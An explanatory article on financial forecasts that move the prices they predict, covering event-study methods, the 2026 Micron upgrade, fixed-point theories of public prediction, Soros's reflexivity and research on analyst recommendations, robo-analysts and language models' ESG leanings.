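# Financial forecasts that move the prices they forecast

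## What it means for a forecast to move a price, and how the effect is measured

A published financial forecast can change the price it describes. When an analyst recommends a share, a rating agency downgrades a government's debt, or a central bank says where it expects interest rates to go, investors trade on the statement and move the price or rate it was about. Social scientists call such a forecast performative, meaning that publishing it changes the probability of the outcome it describes. This makes it harder to grade a forecaster, whether a person or an AI system, since one with enough followers may turn out right partly because they traded on the forecast.

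On 3 December 2026, before the New York exchanges opened, the Goldman Sachs analyst James Schneider raised his rating of the memory-chip maker Micron from neutral to buy. The share was up 3% around the opening bell, according to *Micron Rises 3% on Goldman Sachs Upgrade to Buy* (Moadel, 2026), and closed at $761.10, up 5.8% on the day. *Micron Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German-language market note, attributed the rise to the upgrade. Schneider argued that a shortage of memory chips would last into 2027, though he also cut his target price, the level he expects the share to reach, from $1,250 to $1,100.

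An analyst who predicted a rise in Micron's share price foresaw the rise, rather than caused it, if the price would have risen just as far without his report. If he caused it, he may have given investors a sound reason to value Micron more highly that the price did not yet reflect. Economists call this the information content of an announcement. He may also have prompted investors to buy without telling them anything new. The term price impact covers both cases, because it means the change in price that publication causes through the trades it prompts.

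Whether a forecast seems to have moved a price can depend on when the effect is measured. Micron planned to publish its quarterly results on 17 December. If those results were bound to reveal the shortage that Schneider described, then his report caused a rise on 3 December that would otherwise have come two weeks later. He would look like the cause of the rise if judged that evening, but like a forecaster of it if judged at Christmas.

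### How expectations and trades set a price

A share price is a kind of forecast. If investors agree that a share will be worth $110 in a year, and they want a 10% return for holding it, they will pay $100 today. If they come to expect $121, they will pay $110 today, and the price jumps even though the company has not yet earned any more money. Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* describes an ideal market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" all available information. In such a market, an upgrade that only repeats known facts should not move the price, because the price already reflects those facts.

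Real prices move through trades. Sellers might be offering 300 shares at $100.00, 500 at $100.05 and 1,000 at $100.15. A buyer who wants 1,000 shares at once takes the two cheaper lots and 200 shares at $100.15, which becomes the last traded price. New sellers may soon bring the price back down. But dealers cannot see why the buyer is in a hurry, so they raise their own quotes in case the buyer knows something they do not.

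Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, studied an episode in which the US securities regulator sent company filings to a small group of investors before releasing them to the public. Those investors took minutes, not seconds, to move the price to the level the news implied. Prices adjust faster when everybody gets the news at once. Busse and Green (2002), in *Market efficiency in real time*, studied analysts' views that the television channel CNBC broadcast while the market was open. Prices responded within seconds of the first mention and absorbed positive reports within a minute. Trading intensity doubled in that minute, and buyer-initiated trades rose after the positive reports.

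### The event study

Researchers measure a forecast's effect on a price with an event study, which compares how the price moves around a dated announcement with how it would normally have moved. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) traces the method to a 1933 paper on stock splits and sets out the usual procedure.

The researcher first dates the event and chooses an event window, which might run from the day of the announcement to the day after, to catch news released after the close. The researcher then estimates the share's normal return, commonly with the market model. This means fitting a straight line between the share's daily return, R, and the return on a broad market index, Rm, over an earlier estimation window, often 120 or 250 trading days. The slope, b, is the covariance of the two returns divided by the variance of the market's return, and it measures how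 strongly the share tends to move with the market. The intercept, a, is the share's average return when the market's return is zero. The estimation window ends before the event window begins so that the event does not distort the benchmark.

Subtraction then gives the abnormal return:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

Suppose a share rises 4.0% on the day of an upgrade while the market rises 1.0%, and the estimates from earlier data are a = 0 and b = 1.2. The share's normal return that day is 1.2%, so its abnormal return is 2.8%. If the share falls 0.5% the next day and the market falls 0.2%, the normal return is −0.24% and the abnormal return is about −0.3%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum over the window, here about 2.5%.

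The last step is to test whether the result could be due to chance. The researcher averages over many events and divides the average by its standard error; chance alone would produce a ratio beyond about 2 in either direction roughly one time in twenty. MacKinlay illustrates this with 600 quarterly earnings announcements made by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from 1989 to 1993, sorted by how reported earnings compared with analysts' average forecast. On the day of the 189 announcements that beat the forecast by more than 2.5%, the average abnormal return was 0.965%, with a standard error of 0.104 and so a test statistic of 9.28. The average was −0.679% for the 238 disappointing announcements and −0.091%, less than one standard error from zero, for the 173 that landed near the forecast. Shares with good announcements had already gained a cumulative 1.0% over the twenty days before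 the news, about half of their total move.

The same figures show how little a single event can prove. A standard error of 0.104 across 189 events implies that one such share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of about 1.4% on any one day. The 2.8% in the worked case is therefore almost exactly two standard deviations from zero, on the edge of statistical significance. Over a three-day window, the same 2.8% would be only about 1.1 standard deviations from zero, because random variation accumulates over the extra days. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, accordingly treat a single firm's abnormal return as a case study and prefer to estimate an average effect over many firms.

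The measured effect also depends on the benchmark, as Micron's rise shows. On 3 December the S&P 500 index gained 0.06%, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO*. MarketBeat's *Micron Technology (NASDAQ:MU) Upgraded at The Goldman Sachs Group* gives the share a b of 2.45, so the market model, with a at zero, leaves an abnormal return of about 5.6%. But an index of chip companies rose 3.9% the same day, and subtracting that gain one for one cuts Micron's abnormal return to about 1.9%. The memory maker SanDisk gained more than 12% and the chip designer AMD 7.15%, as Lu (2026) reported in *美股半导体、存储股大涨*, so something was lifting the whole industry. Even the smaller figure could be too high or too low. Schneider's case for a lasting shortage also applies to Micron's competitors, so subtracting the industry's gain may remove part of his effect.

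Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu work out when an abnormal return is a reliable estimate of an event's effect. It is reliable enough over short windows when events fall at random times, but less so in volatile markets, over long horizons, or when the timing of events depends on market conditions. For example, if a researcher estimates b, a share's sensitivity to the market, at 1.2 and the true value is 1.5, the error in the abnormal return is 0.3 percentage points on a day when the market moves 1%, and 1.8 points on a day when it moves 6%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a well-known study of firms with political connections to the incoming US Treasury Secretary in 2008, when daily market moves exceeded 6%. The large effect disappeared once they compared each firm with a portfolio of other shares that had tracked it closely beforehand.

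Analysts choose when to publish, so the assumption that their forecasts are randomly timed is doubtful. Just before the upgrade, Micron was about 43% below its one-year high, according to MarketBeat prices, and CNA describes a market recovering from sharp losses in November. The price change measured around the upgrade may therefore include part of that recovery.

### What an abnormal return mixes together

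Even with a perfect benchmark, an event study measures the size of a price move but can't show the reason for it. An abnormal return of 2.8% looks the same whether investors learned something worth 2.8% or rushed to buy only because a famous bank had spoken.

It also cannot, by itself, separate the announcement from other news in the same window. *Are Analysts' Forecasts Informative to the General Public?* (2013) uses intraday prices to make the sceptical case that analysts often revise their forecasts directly after significant news about a company, so the daily return credited to the analyst includes the effect of the earlier news. Researchers call this piggybacking. In contrast, *Analysts' stock recommendations are not only independent, they're useful* (2015) summarises an intraday study of company news between 2003 and 2010, in which only 28% of revised recommendations agreed with the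 news they followed. That is hard to reconcile with the view that analysts merely echo the company, although a contrary opinion can move a price by pressure just as a supportive one can.

### Three tests that help to separate them

When buyers act without news and push a share above what most investors think it is worth, sellers should reverse the rise, so a price change that lasts suggests that it reflected information. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Are analysts' recommendations informative?*, examined 537 companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2002 to 2007 and identified "jumps", which are price changes within 15 minutes that were too large for the share's usual volatility. The jumps averaged 3.01% in size, and the average return over the following hour was zero, which they interpreted as a sign that the price had adjusted permanently. However, a reversal could take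 longer than an hour, and if the average combines upward and downward jumps, which were about equally common, reversals in opposite directions would cancel out.

Slow reversals are hard to detect. With the daily variation implied by MacKinlay's sample, a researcher would need about 160 events to distinguish a 1% reversal over twenty days from chance. The test can also mislead when a forecast changes the facts. A downgrade that raises a company's borrowing costs may leave the company weaker, in which case there is no reason to expect the price to recover. Theorists call such a forecast a fixed point, meaning that it is correct once everyone has reacted to it.

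If a newspaper reprints an old story, or a rating agency redraws its scale without reassessing anyone, any price response must come from the publication itself. In 2002 many brokers replaced five-grade rating systems with three-grade ones, so thousands of labels could change with no new opinion behind them. Bradley and colleagues excluded these relabellings from their sample because they were unlikely to contain information, but that makes the relabellings useful for isolating price impact. Jackson and colleagues studied early filings, where the delay before public release varied at random while the contents of a filing stayed the same. The speed at which the price absorbed the news followed the delay traders could predict more closely than the actual delay, so it depended on how long traders expected their advantage to last as well as on the facts in the filing.

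Measuring a forecast's effect on a price requires an exact time stamp. If a price moves before the analyst publishes, the analyst did not move it, unless word leaked. The dispute over piggybacking depended on this timing. In 2009, Altinkilic and Hansen found that prices barely moved in the minutes around a recommendation and that most of the change came earlier. They took their times from I/B/E/S, the standard database of analysts' forecasts. Bradley and colleagues checked the database against the news wires and found 305 recommendations that the wires had carried earlier, by 2.4 hours on average. The 30-minute return on those recommendations was −0.07% for upgrades and −0.09% for downgrades when centred on the database's times, but +1.83% and −2.10% when centred on the newswire times. The apparent early move was the reaction to the recommendations, which the database had recorded too late.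 Hoechle, Schaub and Schmid, in *Time Stamp Errors and the Stock Price Reaction to Analyst Recommendation*, likewise found that late dates in the same database lead researchers to understate the announcement return and overstate the move before it.

The correction is convincing, but its size may not apply to ordinary recommendations. Bradley and colleagues found a newswire story for only about 14% of the nearly 4,000 daytime recommendations they looked up, and reporters presumably favour the ones that matter. Some clients may also hear a recommendation before its public time stamp. Heidle and Li, in *Information leakage and opportunistic behavior before analyst recommendations*, found signs of leakage in dealers' quotes two to three hours before analysts' reports came out. Precise time stamps establish only the order of events, so they can rule out earlier news as the cause of a jump, but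 the other two tests are still needed to distinguish information from buying pressure.

### The channels

Whether a price move should later reverse depends on how the forecast caused it, and one announcement can affect the price in several ways at once.

| Channel | How the forecast moves the price | What theory predicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Investors learn something the price did not yet reflect | The price stays near its new level |
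| Attention | People who had not considered the asset notice it, and some buy | The price drifts back if there was no news |
| Forced trades | A rule or contract obliges holders to sell after a downgrade | The price recovers when the selling ends, unless the sales did lasting harm |
| Coordination among lenders | Each lender withdraws because the others have seen the same warning | The price can stay low, since dearer credit makes default likelier |
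| Commitment by an authority | A central bank says where it means to set the interest rate it controls | The effect lasts while investors believe the bank |
| Adoption of a model | Traders price an asset with the same formula | The effect lasts while they keep using it |

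## The feedback loop in equations, and Soros's theory of reflexivity

Whichever channel carries a forecast into a price, one equation can describe how far the price moves. Let V be the price that would hold if nobody published the forecast, F the forecast, and P the price once investors have reacted. The pass-through, k, is the fraction of the gap between V and F that publication closes:

P = (1 − k)V + kF

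Subtracting P from F gives the forecaster's error:

F − P = (1 − k)F − (1 − k)V = (1 − k)(F − V)

Without publication, the forecast's error would have been F − V, so publication multiplies the error by 1 − k. If a share would trade at $100 without the forecast and an analyst forecasts $110, publication changes the error from $10 to $10 × (1 − k).

| Pass-through k | Price after publication | Forecast minus price |
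|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody reacts) | $100 | $10 |
| 0.4 | $104 | $6 |
| 1 | $110 | $0 |
| 1.5 (investors overshoot) | $115 | −$5 |
| −0.5 (people act against the forecast) | $95 | $15 |

With a pass-through of 0.4, the analyst's error falls by $4, although he knows no more than before. With a pass-through of 1, he is exactly right, and would have been if he had forecast $90 or $150. A negative pass-through, which can occur when a forecast of high prices persuades producers to supply more, makes his forecast look less accurate than it was.

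Anyone who grades the analyst sees F and P but not V. A forecast of $110 followed by a price of $104 fits a V of $104 with a k of 0, a V of $100 with a k of 0.4, and a V of $98 with a k of 0.5. An event study estimates V from a benchmark, so an error in the benchmark becomes an error in k. If the chip index is the right benchmark for Micron, the share would have closed at about $747 without Schneider's report, instead of $761, and the report moved the price about 4% of the way to his $1,100 target. If the broad market is the right benchmark, the report moved it about 11% of the way. Both estimates are for a single day, while the target is for a price some months away. If the price later reverses, k falls back towards zero.

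### Can a public forecast be correct?

In this linear model a correct forecast always exists, because publishing V leaves the price unchanged. That is a strong assumption, since publishing V does change the price if people had been expecting something else. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can negate themselves, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

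The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. The rumour comes true because the depositors believed it. If they had all believed the bank was safe, it would have survived, so either forecast could have proved correct. This can also happen when investors lend to governments.

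Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) answered Morgenstern's objection with a model of a commodity market. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls the same year. Both concern whether a forecaster can allow in advance for people's reactions to the forecast.

Suppose farmers decide how much to plant according to the price they expect at harvest, and the harvest price is 150 minus half the price they expected. Without a published forecast, they expect last year's price of 80, so the harvest price is 110. A forecaster who predicts 110 and doesn't publish it is right. If she publishes 110 and the farmers believe her, they plant more and the price is only 95. If she publishes 100 and they believe her, the price is 100. So a correct public forecast exists, but it differs from the correct private one.

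The general proof does not depend on these numbers. If the price must lie between 0 and 200, the reaction curve can be drawn on a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting price up the side. Forecast and price are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. At a forecast of 0 the price can't be below 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At a forecast of 200 the price can't be above 200, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve without breaks must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. To prove the same for many prices at once, Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that extends this argument to any number of dimensions.

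The proof requires limits on the price. If every forecast pushed the price to 5 above the forecast, with no ceiling, the curve would run parallel to the diagonal and never meet it. The proof also requires the curve to be continuous. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large epidemic exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the epidemic.

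A bank rescue could work the same way. If a bank will fail without a rescue, and the government rescues it whenever the published probability of failure exceeds 50%, then the bank is certain to fail after a forecast of 30% and certain to survive after a forecast of 80%. The curve jumps from 100% to 0% at a forecast of 50% without touching the diagonal, so no forecast is correct.

If the government responds more gradually, a correct forecast exists again, but it is not much easier to find. Suppose the chance of a rescue rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to certainty at 55%. A forecast of 50% then produces a 50% chance of failure. But a forecast of 51% produces a 40% chance, so moving one point from the correct forecast creates an error of eleven points. This is the linear equation with a pass-through of −10.

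### What the forecaster has to know

The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. In the farming example, if only half the farmers believe the forecast and the rest still expect 80, publishing 100 leads to a price of 105, and the correct forecast is 104. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild, in which farmers' output responds to price with a delay. In this extension, the market price reaches equilibrium if the public forecast is perfect, but not otherwise.

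Jordan weakened the existence result in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980). He modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo's more recent result is more favourable, showing that a forecaster who learns from repeated outcomes and randomises can be right on average even when the reaction curve has jumps, although such forecasts may be nearly useless for telling one case from another.

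Palacio-Vera's own model lets people revise their expectations after each mistake and divides them by how they respond to others. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what everyone else does, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If everybody is a tracker, a forecast that everybody believes can be correct even when no private forecast could be. In Merton's bank, for example, an outside observer may be unable to tell whether a run will start, but a trusted announcement can determine whether it does, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge of the bank.

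### Soros's theory of reflexivity

The hedge fund investor George Soros described a broader version of this feedback in his 1987 book *The Alchemy of Finance*. As a student in London, he had chosen the philosopher Karl Popper as his tutor. Popper's view that nobody can be certain of a theory led Soros to doubt economists' assumption of perfect knowledge in their models of competition.

In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (*Journal of Economic Methodology*, 2014), Soros argues that people who take part in events use their thinking both to understand the situation, which he calls the cognitive function, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative function. Saying "it is raining" does not affect the weather, so we can check the statement against the facts. But saying "I love you" may change how the other person behaves, and their response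 may change whether the statement is true. Reflexivity is his term for this two-way connection between what people think and what happens.

In the 1987 book Soros wrote it as a pair of equations, which Kwong (2009), in *Mathematical analysis of Soros's theory of reflexivity*, quotes:

y = f(x) and x = φ(y)

In the first equation, people's view, y, depends on the situation, x. In the second, the situation depends on their view. Kwong illustrates this with an exchange rate as x and an interest rate as y.

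In the linear model, V is fixed, and a forecast can pull the price away from it. Soros's main addition is that the price can change V. He complains that behavioural economists study how investors misprice a share but ignore what the mispricing does to the company.

His main example is the boom in American conglomerates in the late 1960s. These companies grew by buying other companies, often with their own shares, and investors valued them for their rising earnings per share. Suppose a conglomerate has 100 shares and earns $100, or $1 a share, and investors pay $20 a share because they expect growth. It buys a company that also earns $100 but sells for only $1,000, and pays with 50 new shares. The combined company earns $200 on 150 shares, or $1.33 a share, a rise of a third with no improvement in either business. If investors had paid only $10 a share, the conglomerate would have had to issue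 100 new shares, and its earnings per share would have stayed at $1. The high share price therefore produced the earnings growth that seemed to justify it. To get the same rise again, the conglomerate must buy a company that earns $200, and then one that earns $400, so eventually it runs out of large enough companies to buy.

In *Financial Markets*, a lecture in Budapest, Soros (2009) says the turning point came when one such company, Leasco, failed to take over a large New York bank. He recalls that the president of another company, Ogden, told him afterwards, "I have no audience to play to."

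Soros sees the same mistake in lending. In the 1970s banks judged whether countries such as Brazil could repay by comparing their debts with their exports or national income. The banks treated these ratios as objective, but their own lending was improving the ratios, which encouraged more lending until the crisis of 1982.

### The boom-bust sequence

According to Soros, a bubble needs a real trend and a misconception about it. In the conglomerate boom, the trend was rising earnings per share and the misconception was that the rise did not depend on the share price. Few investors notice the trend at first. Once more of them do, their buying strengthens it. A setback may then test the boom. If the boom survives, investors become more confident and begin to ignore bad news. Prices move further from what the companies can support until investors recognise the misconception. Soros calls the next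 stage a twilight period, when people keep buying although they no longer believe in the boom. Eventually the trend turns and prices crash. The fall is usually faster than the rise, because investors who borrowed to buy have to sell. Pessimism then goes too far, and prices recover a little.

Soros argues that feedback is usually negative, meaning that it brings people's views and the facts closer together, and that positive feedback, which drives them apart, cannot last. In *The Theory of Reflexivity*, a speech to economists in Washington, Soros (1994) concedes that reflexivity occurs "only intermittently" and that his book overstated the case by presenting it as a general theory.

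Kwong's analysis gives these two conditions a precise meaning. He runs the equations in turn, so that the situation shapes people's view, which shapes the next situation. A fixed point is a pair of values that reproduce each other. It is stable if the product of the slopes of f and φ is less than 1 in size, and unstable if the product is more than 1 in size. With a product of 0.5, a gap of 10 between the exchange rate and its fixed point shrinks to 5 and then 2.5. With a product of 1.2, it grows to 12 and then 14.4. Soros's equations can have an equilibrium, although he presented his theory as an alternative to equilibrium. They add the possibility that the market won't return to it after a disturbance.

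The same rule holds in the linear model. If V is $100 and a forecaster publishes $110, then publishes each new price as the next forecast, a pass-through of 0.4 moves the price to $104, then $101.60, then $100.64. The price would move further from V each time if the pass-through were above 1.

Soros limited reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants". He asked whether a computerised trading program is one, noting that language, emotions and culture distinguish humans. In a postscript, he wrote that a response by Beinhocker (2013) had persuaded him that reflexivity may not be confined to the social sciences. Kwong's equations can be used without deciding whether a program thinks, because they include only a rule that turns the situation into a forecast or an opinion and a rule that turns the opinion into trades, and a program could supply both.

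### Two objections

Economists can fairly object that their models already contained this feedback. In a rational-expectations model, what people expect affects what happens, and the economist looks for expectations that turn out to be right on average. Those expectations are the fixed point of the 1954 proofs. Perdomo connects the proofs with the Lucas critique of 1976, in which Lucas warned that statistical relationships estimated under one government policy may fail under another because people change what they expect.

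Soros replies that such models assume a single correct set of expectations on which everyone's views converge, with only random errors. He regards that as an extreme case of negative feedback. Frydman and Goldberg (2013) support him in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, arguing that existing models leave out Knightian uncertainty, in which people do not know the probabilities of what may happen.

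This reply narrows Soros's claim to originality. Both approaches include feedback, but they differ on how much people can know and whether they will find the fixed point. Soros has a good case there, because Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs far more knowledge than any real one has. But he told the 1994 audience that he had not bothered to learn efficient-market theory, which makes his account of what economists believe less reliable.

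The objection that reflexivity predicts little is harder to answer. Soros says that the order of the stages in a bubble is predictable but their length and strength are not, and that his model cannot predict whether a boom will survive a test. He expected the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 to end what he called a "super-bubble" of credit, but it kept growing for another decade. In 2008 he judged the direction of markets correctly but lost money because his positions were too large for such volatile markets. The sequence can fit almost any history, because a boom that continues can be said to have passed its test and one that ends to have reached its turning point.

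Soros admits that by Popper's standards his theory is no more scientific than the one he attacks, and calls it "still very rudimentary". He defends it by arguing that a trader can treat each position as a hypothesis and abandon it when the price proves him wrong, and he offers his own record as evidence. Even a very good record can't show whether the profits came from the theory, his judgement or luck. The individual mechanisms are easier to test. For example, a researcher can count the shares a conglomerate issued and the earnings it bought, and calculate how much of its growth came from its own high share price.

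## Analyst recommendations and the minutes after they are published

Analyst recommendations suit such tests because each one has a direction and a publication time, and databases hold well over 100,000 of them. Most come from sell-side analysts, who work for the brokers and investment banks that trade shares on behalf of investors. They rate each company they follow on a scale that usually runs from strong buy to sell, or just buy, hold and sell. Researchers mainly study changes in these ratings, because investors already know about a rating that has stood for months.

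A broker sends the report to its own clients first. Newswires then pick up some recommendations, television channels repeat a few of those, and databases such as I/B/E/S collect them. Some clients seem to hear of a recommendation days before the broker publishes it. Puckett (2004) found that institutional investors bought unusually heavily from five days before an analyst's first recommendation on a company became public. The buying was heavier ahead of strong-buy ratings and ratings by star analysts. He inferred that brokers tip off some clients, who can give the brokers more business in return. A study that measures price changes only from the day of publication misses any rise that this early buying causes.

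### The founding studies

In *The Anatomy of the Performance of Buy and Sell Recommendations*, Stickel (1995) found that the short-term price reaction to a recommendation depends on its strength, how much it changed from the previous one and whether the analyst revises their earnings forecast at the same time. It also depends on the size of the company, the size of the broker and the analyst's reputation. Broker size and reputation may matter because well-known analysts at large brokers do better research, or because more investors act on what they publish.

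Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell recommendations by 14 large US brokers between 1989 and 1991. Over three days, shares gained about 3% after a buy recommendation and lost nearly 5% after a sell, compared with companies of similar size. Few of the recommendations coincided with public news or contained facts previously unavailable to investors. Prices then kept moving in the same direction, a pattern called drift. Shares gained another 2.4% within a short period after a buy recommendation and lost another 9.1% over six months after a sell.

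In Womack's figures, only about a third of the total fall after a sell recommendation came in the first three days. This continued drift in the direction of the recommendation suggests that the analysts had judged the companies correctly and that investors were slow to believe them. Investors who follow a recommendation late can also prolong a move, but that is a weak explanation for a six-month fall.

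The drift has since faded. In *Can Analysts Pick Stocks for the Long-Run?* (2016), Gocek summarises a study that found no drift distinguishable from zero between 2003 and 2010. The study's main candidate explanation was lower trading costs, which let investors act on a recommendation at once, so the whole effect falls within a short window. This makes the market more efficient but removes one of the better signs that analysts had useful information.

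### The first minutes

Busse and Green's study of CNBC found that prices adjusted to positive reports within a minute. Traders who acted within 15 seconds of the first mention made small but significant profits. Prices took longer to adjust to negative reports, around 15 minutes. Busse and Green suggested that the cost of short selling may explain the delay. Traders who want to sell a share they don't own have to borrow it first.

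A television mention can also move a price when it contains no news, so a fast price move alone does not show that investors learned anything. Whether the price later reverses is a better guide, but Bradley and colleagues' earlier study averaged upward and downward jumps together. A follow-up, *The Information Content of Analysts' Recommendations Revisited* (Bradley, Clarke and colleagues, 2016), separates the two directions for "influential" recommendations, those that coincided with a jump. In the 15 minutes around publication, upgraded shares gained 3.32% on average and downgraded shares lost 3.64%. Over the next two and a half hours, upgraded shares rose another 0.18% and downgraded shares fell another 0.44%, too little to exploit after trading costs.

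So neither group's price moves reversed that day. The result is stronger than it looks, because choosing recommendations by the size of the price move also picks out any cases where investors overreacted, and those should reverse most. But it covers only a few hours.

### How few recommendations visibly move a price

Most recommendations move prices very little, which an average return can hide. *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?* (Loh and Stulz, 2010) starts with 154,134 recommendations from 1994 to 2006, then removes those issued within a day of an earnings announcement or company guidance, and those issued on days when several analysts published ratings on the same company. Among one-grade downgrades, this shrank the average two-day abnormal return from −3.55% to −1.56%, so more than half of the average fall came from recommendations issued on days with other news. The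 filter may be too strict, though, because other analysts sometimes follow an influential downgrade with ratings of their own on the same day, which would exclude it from the sample.

Loh and Stulz called a change influential if the two-day abnormal return was in the right direction and exceeded

1.96 × √2 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns over the previous three months, and √2 adjusts it to two days. For a share with a σ of 1.4%, the return would have to exceed about 3.9%. Only 11.7% of changes passed. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% in the right direction, so analysts do sometimes move prices, but an investor would usually be unable to distinguish the effect of a rating change from an ordinary day's trading. About one analyst in four never made an influential change. Among the rest, about one change in five was influential.

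A report's content does not fully explain its influence. On 1 November 2007 Meredith Whitney, an analyst at CIBC World Markets, downgraded Citigroup. The bank's shares fell 6.9%, and its chief executive resigned two days later. Other analysts had downgraded the bank for similar reasons in the preceding weeks.

Loh and Stulz estimated what makes a recommendation more likely to be influential. Being ranked as a star by the magazine *Institutional Investor* added 3.8 percentage points to the probability, compared with a base of 11.7%. A previous influential call on any share added 2.9 points, and moving away from the other analysts' average rating added 2.7. Influential recommendations were also more common for small companies and those that few analysts followed closely. The accuracy of an analyst's earnings forecasts added little. Loh and Stulz attribute the pattern to skill, but fame could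 also explain it, because an analyst who has moved a price once will have a larger audience next time.

*Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* (Fang and Yasuda, 2013) helps separate analysts' skill from their influence on prices. It uses data from 1994 to 2009 to compare portfolios built on star analysts' recommendations with portfolios built on other analysts' recommendations. For investors who could trade before publication, the stars' portfolios earned up to 0.6% a month more after adjusting for risk. For investors without advance access, only the top-ranked stars kept an advantage, of 0.3% a month on buy recommendations. Much of the stars' apparent value therefore comes from the price move that publication sets off. But the stars also outperformed before they were ranked, which their later fame cannot explain.

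Skilled analysts may also change their ratings less often. *Speed and Expertise in Stock Picking*, the last article Womack worked on before his death in 2015, identifies how often an analyst changes ratings as the best predictor of the value of those changes, with analysts who make fewer changes doing better.

### The dispute over what moved the price

Altınkılıç and Hansen (2009), in *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions*, argued that analysts mostly react to prices, whereas all the studies above assume that prices react to analysts. They found average returns of only 0.03% for upgrades and −0.03% for downgrades in the half hour around a daytime revision. Analysts tended to upgrade after good news and downgrade after bad news, which is the piggybacking described earlier. Altınkılıç and Hansen concluded that revisions usually give investors no new information, and that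 policymakers overestimate the effect of analysts' stock picks.

Their result depends on the times in the I/B/E/S database, and Bradley and colleagues showed that many of these are later than the actual publication times. The database's operator told them that, before it introduced a new collection tool, it relied on batch files from brokers and recorded when a file arrived, not when the broker published the report. The share of recommendations that it time-stamped outside trading hours rose from about 39% in 2002 to about 75% in the following years.

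Bradley and colleagues' returns differ greatly according to which recommendations they measured and how:

| Recommendations, 2002–2007 | Upgrades | Downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime by the database's clock, 30-minute return | +0.22% | −0.25% |
| Matched to an earlier newswire story, 30-minute return at the corrected time | +1.83% | −2.10% |
| Overnight, from previous close to next opening | +1.83% | −1.49% |
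| Daytime with no newswire story, return over the night before | +0.82% | −0.84% |

The corrected figures rest on only 112 upgrades and 124 downgrades, because newswires had covered few of the recommendations. For the others, Bradley and colleagues relied on the last row of the table, which shows that shares had already moved by the opening on days when the database recorded a daytime recommendation. They took this as a sign that many of these recommendations had come out before the market opened. If so, roughly 45% of the upgrades would have come out before the opening, since 0.82% is about 45% of the usual overnight reaction.

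But Altınkılıç and Hansen's theory predicts the same pattern. If a company wins a large contract in the evening, its shares open higher the next morning, and an analyst may upgrade it at eleven. Bradley and colleagues got similar results after dropping days with earnings announcements or company guidance, but days with news of a contract, lawsuit or takeover offer would remain in the data. Bradley and colleagues' case is strong for recommendations with newswire stories but only suggestive for the rest.

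They also compared analysts with other sources of news. After excluding quarter-hours in which two kinds of announcement coincided, they found that a jump accompanied 25% of recommendations, 16% of earnings announcements and 10.5% of companies' own guidance. Jumps occurred in only 0.44% of all quarter-hours. Including the overlapping announcements reverses the ranking, with jumps accompanying 28% of recommendations, 36% of earnings announcements and 39% of guidance. Companies often publish earnings and guidance together, so the exclusion removes many of the most important company announcements. The comparison is stronger evidence that analysts can move prices than that they matter more than earnings.

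Li, Ramesh and colleagues (2015) challenged the theory on different grounds in *Do Analyst Stock Recommendations Piggyback on Recent Corporate News?* As mentioned earlier, they found that only about 28% of revisions agreed with the preceding company news, and they argue that even those revisions help investors understand the news. An analyst who explains why a contract matters may move the price without revealing any new fact, much as Womack's analysts did.

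Loh and Stulz defend analysts but agree with the critics that most recommendations are uninformative. The open question is how to divide a price change between a recommendation and other news that arrives the same night, since a single opening price reflects both. Better time stamps cannot separate the two effects while the market is closed.

### Automated analysts and analysts who use AI

A recommendation can be good without having much effect on the price. Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli (2022), in *Human versus Machine*, studied "robo-analysts", programs that produce ratings with some human help. The programs issued a more even mix of buy, hold and sell ratings than human analysts did, and portfolios of their buy recommendations performed better. Prices nevertheless reacted less to their ratings than to those of human analysts, which suggests that few investors traded on them.

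Human analysts now use language models to write their reports, and the models may affect the analysts' opinions. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) tested this for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. They first asked ten models survey questions designed for investors, 100 times each. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models rated the financial importance of environmental and social issues at 2.84, while professional fund managers rated it at 2.29. The models also agreed with one another far more than the managers did.

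Li and Yu used an AI-text detector on more than 36,000 reports that leading brokers published in 2023 and 2024. After analysts began to use language models, they became more likely to upgrade companies with high ESG scores or rate them a buy. They also became more optimistic about those companies than other analysts were, and slightly less optimistic about companies with low scores. AI-written text is an imperfect guide to how much a model influenced a rating, and analysts who adopted the tools may have been changing their views anyway.

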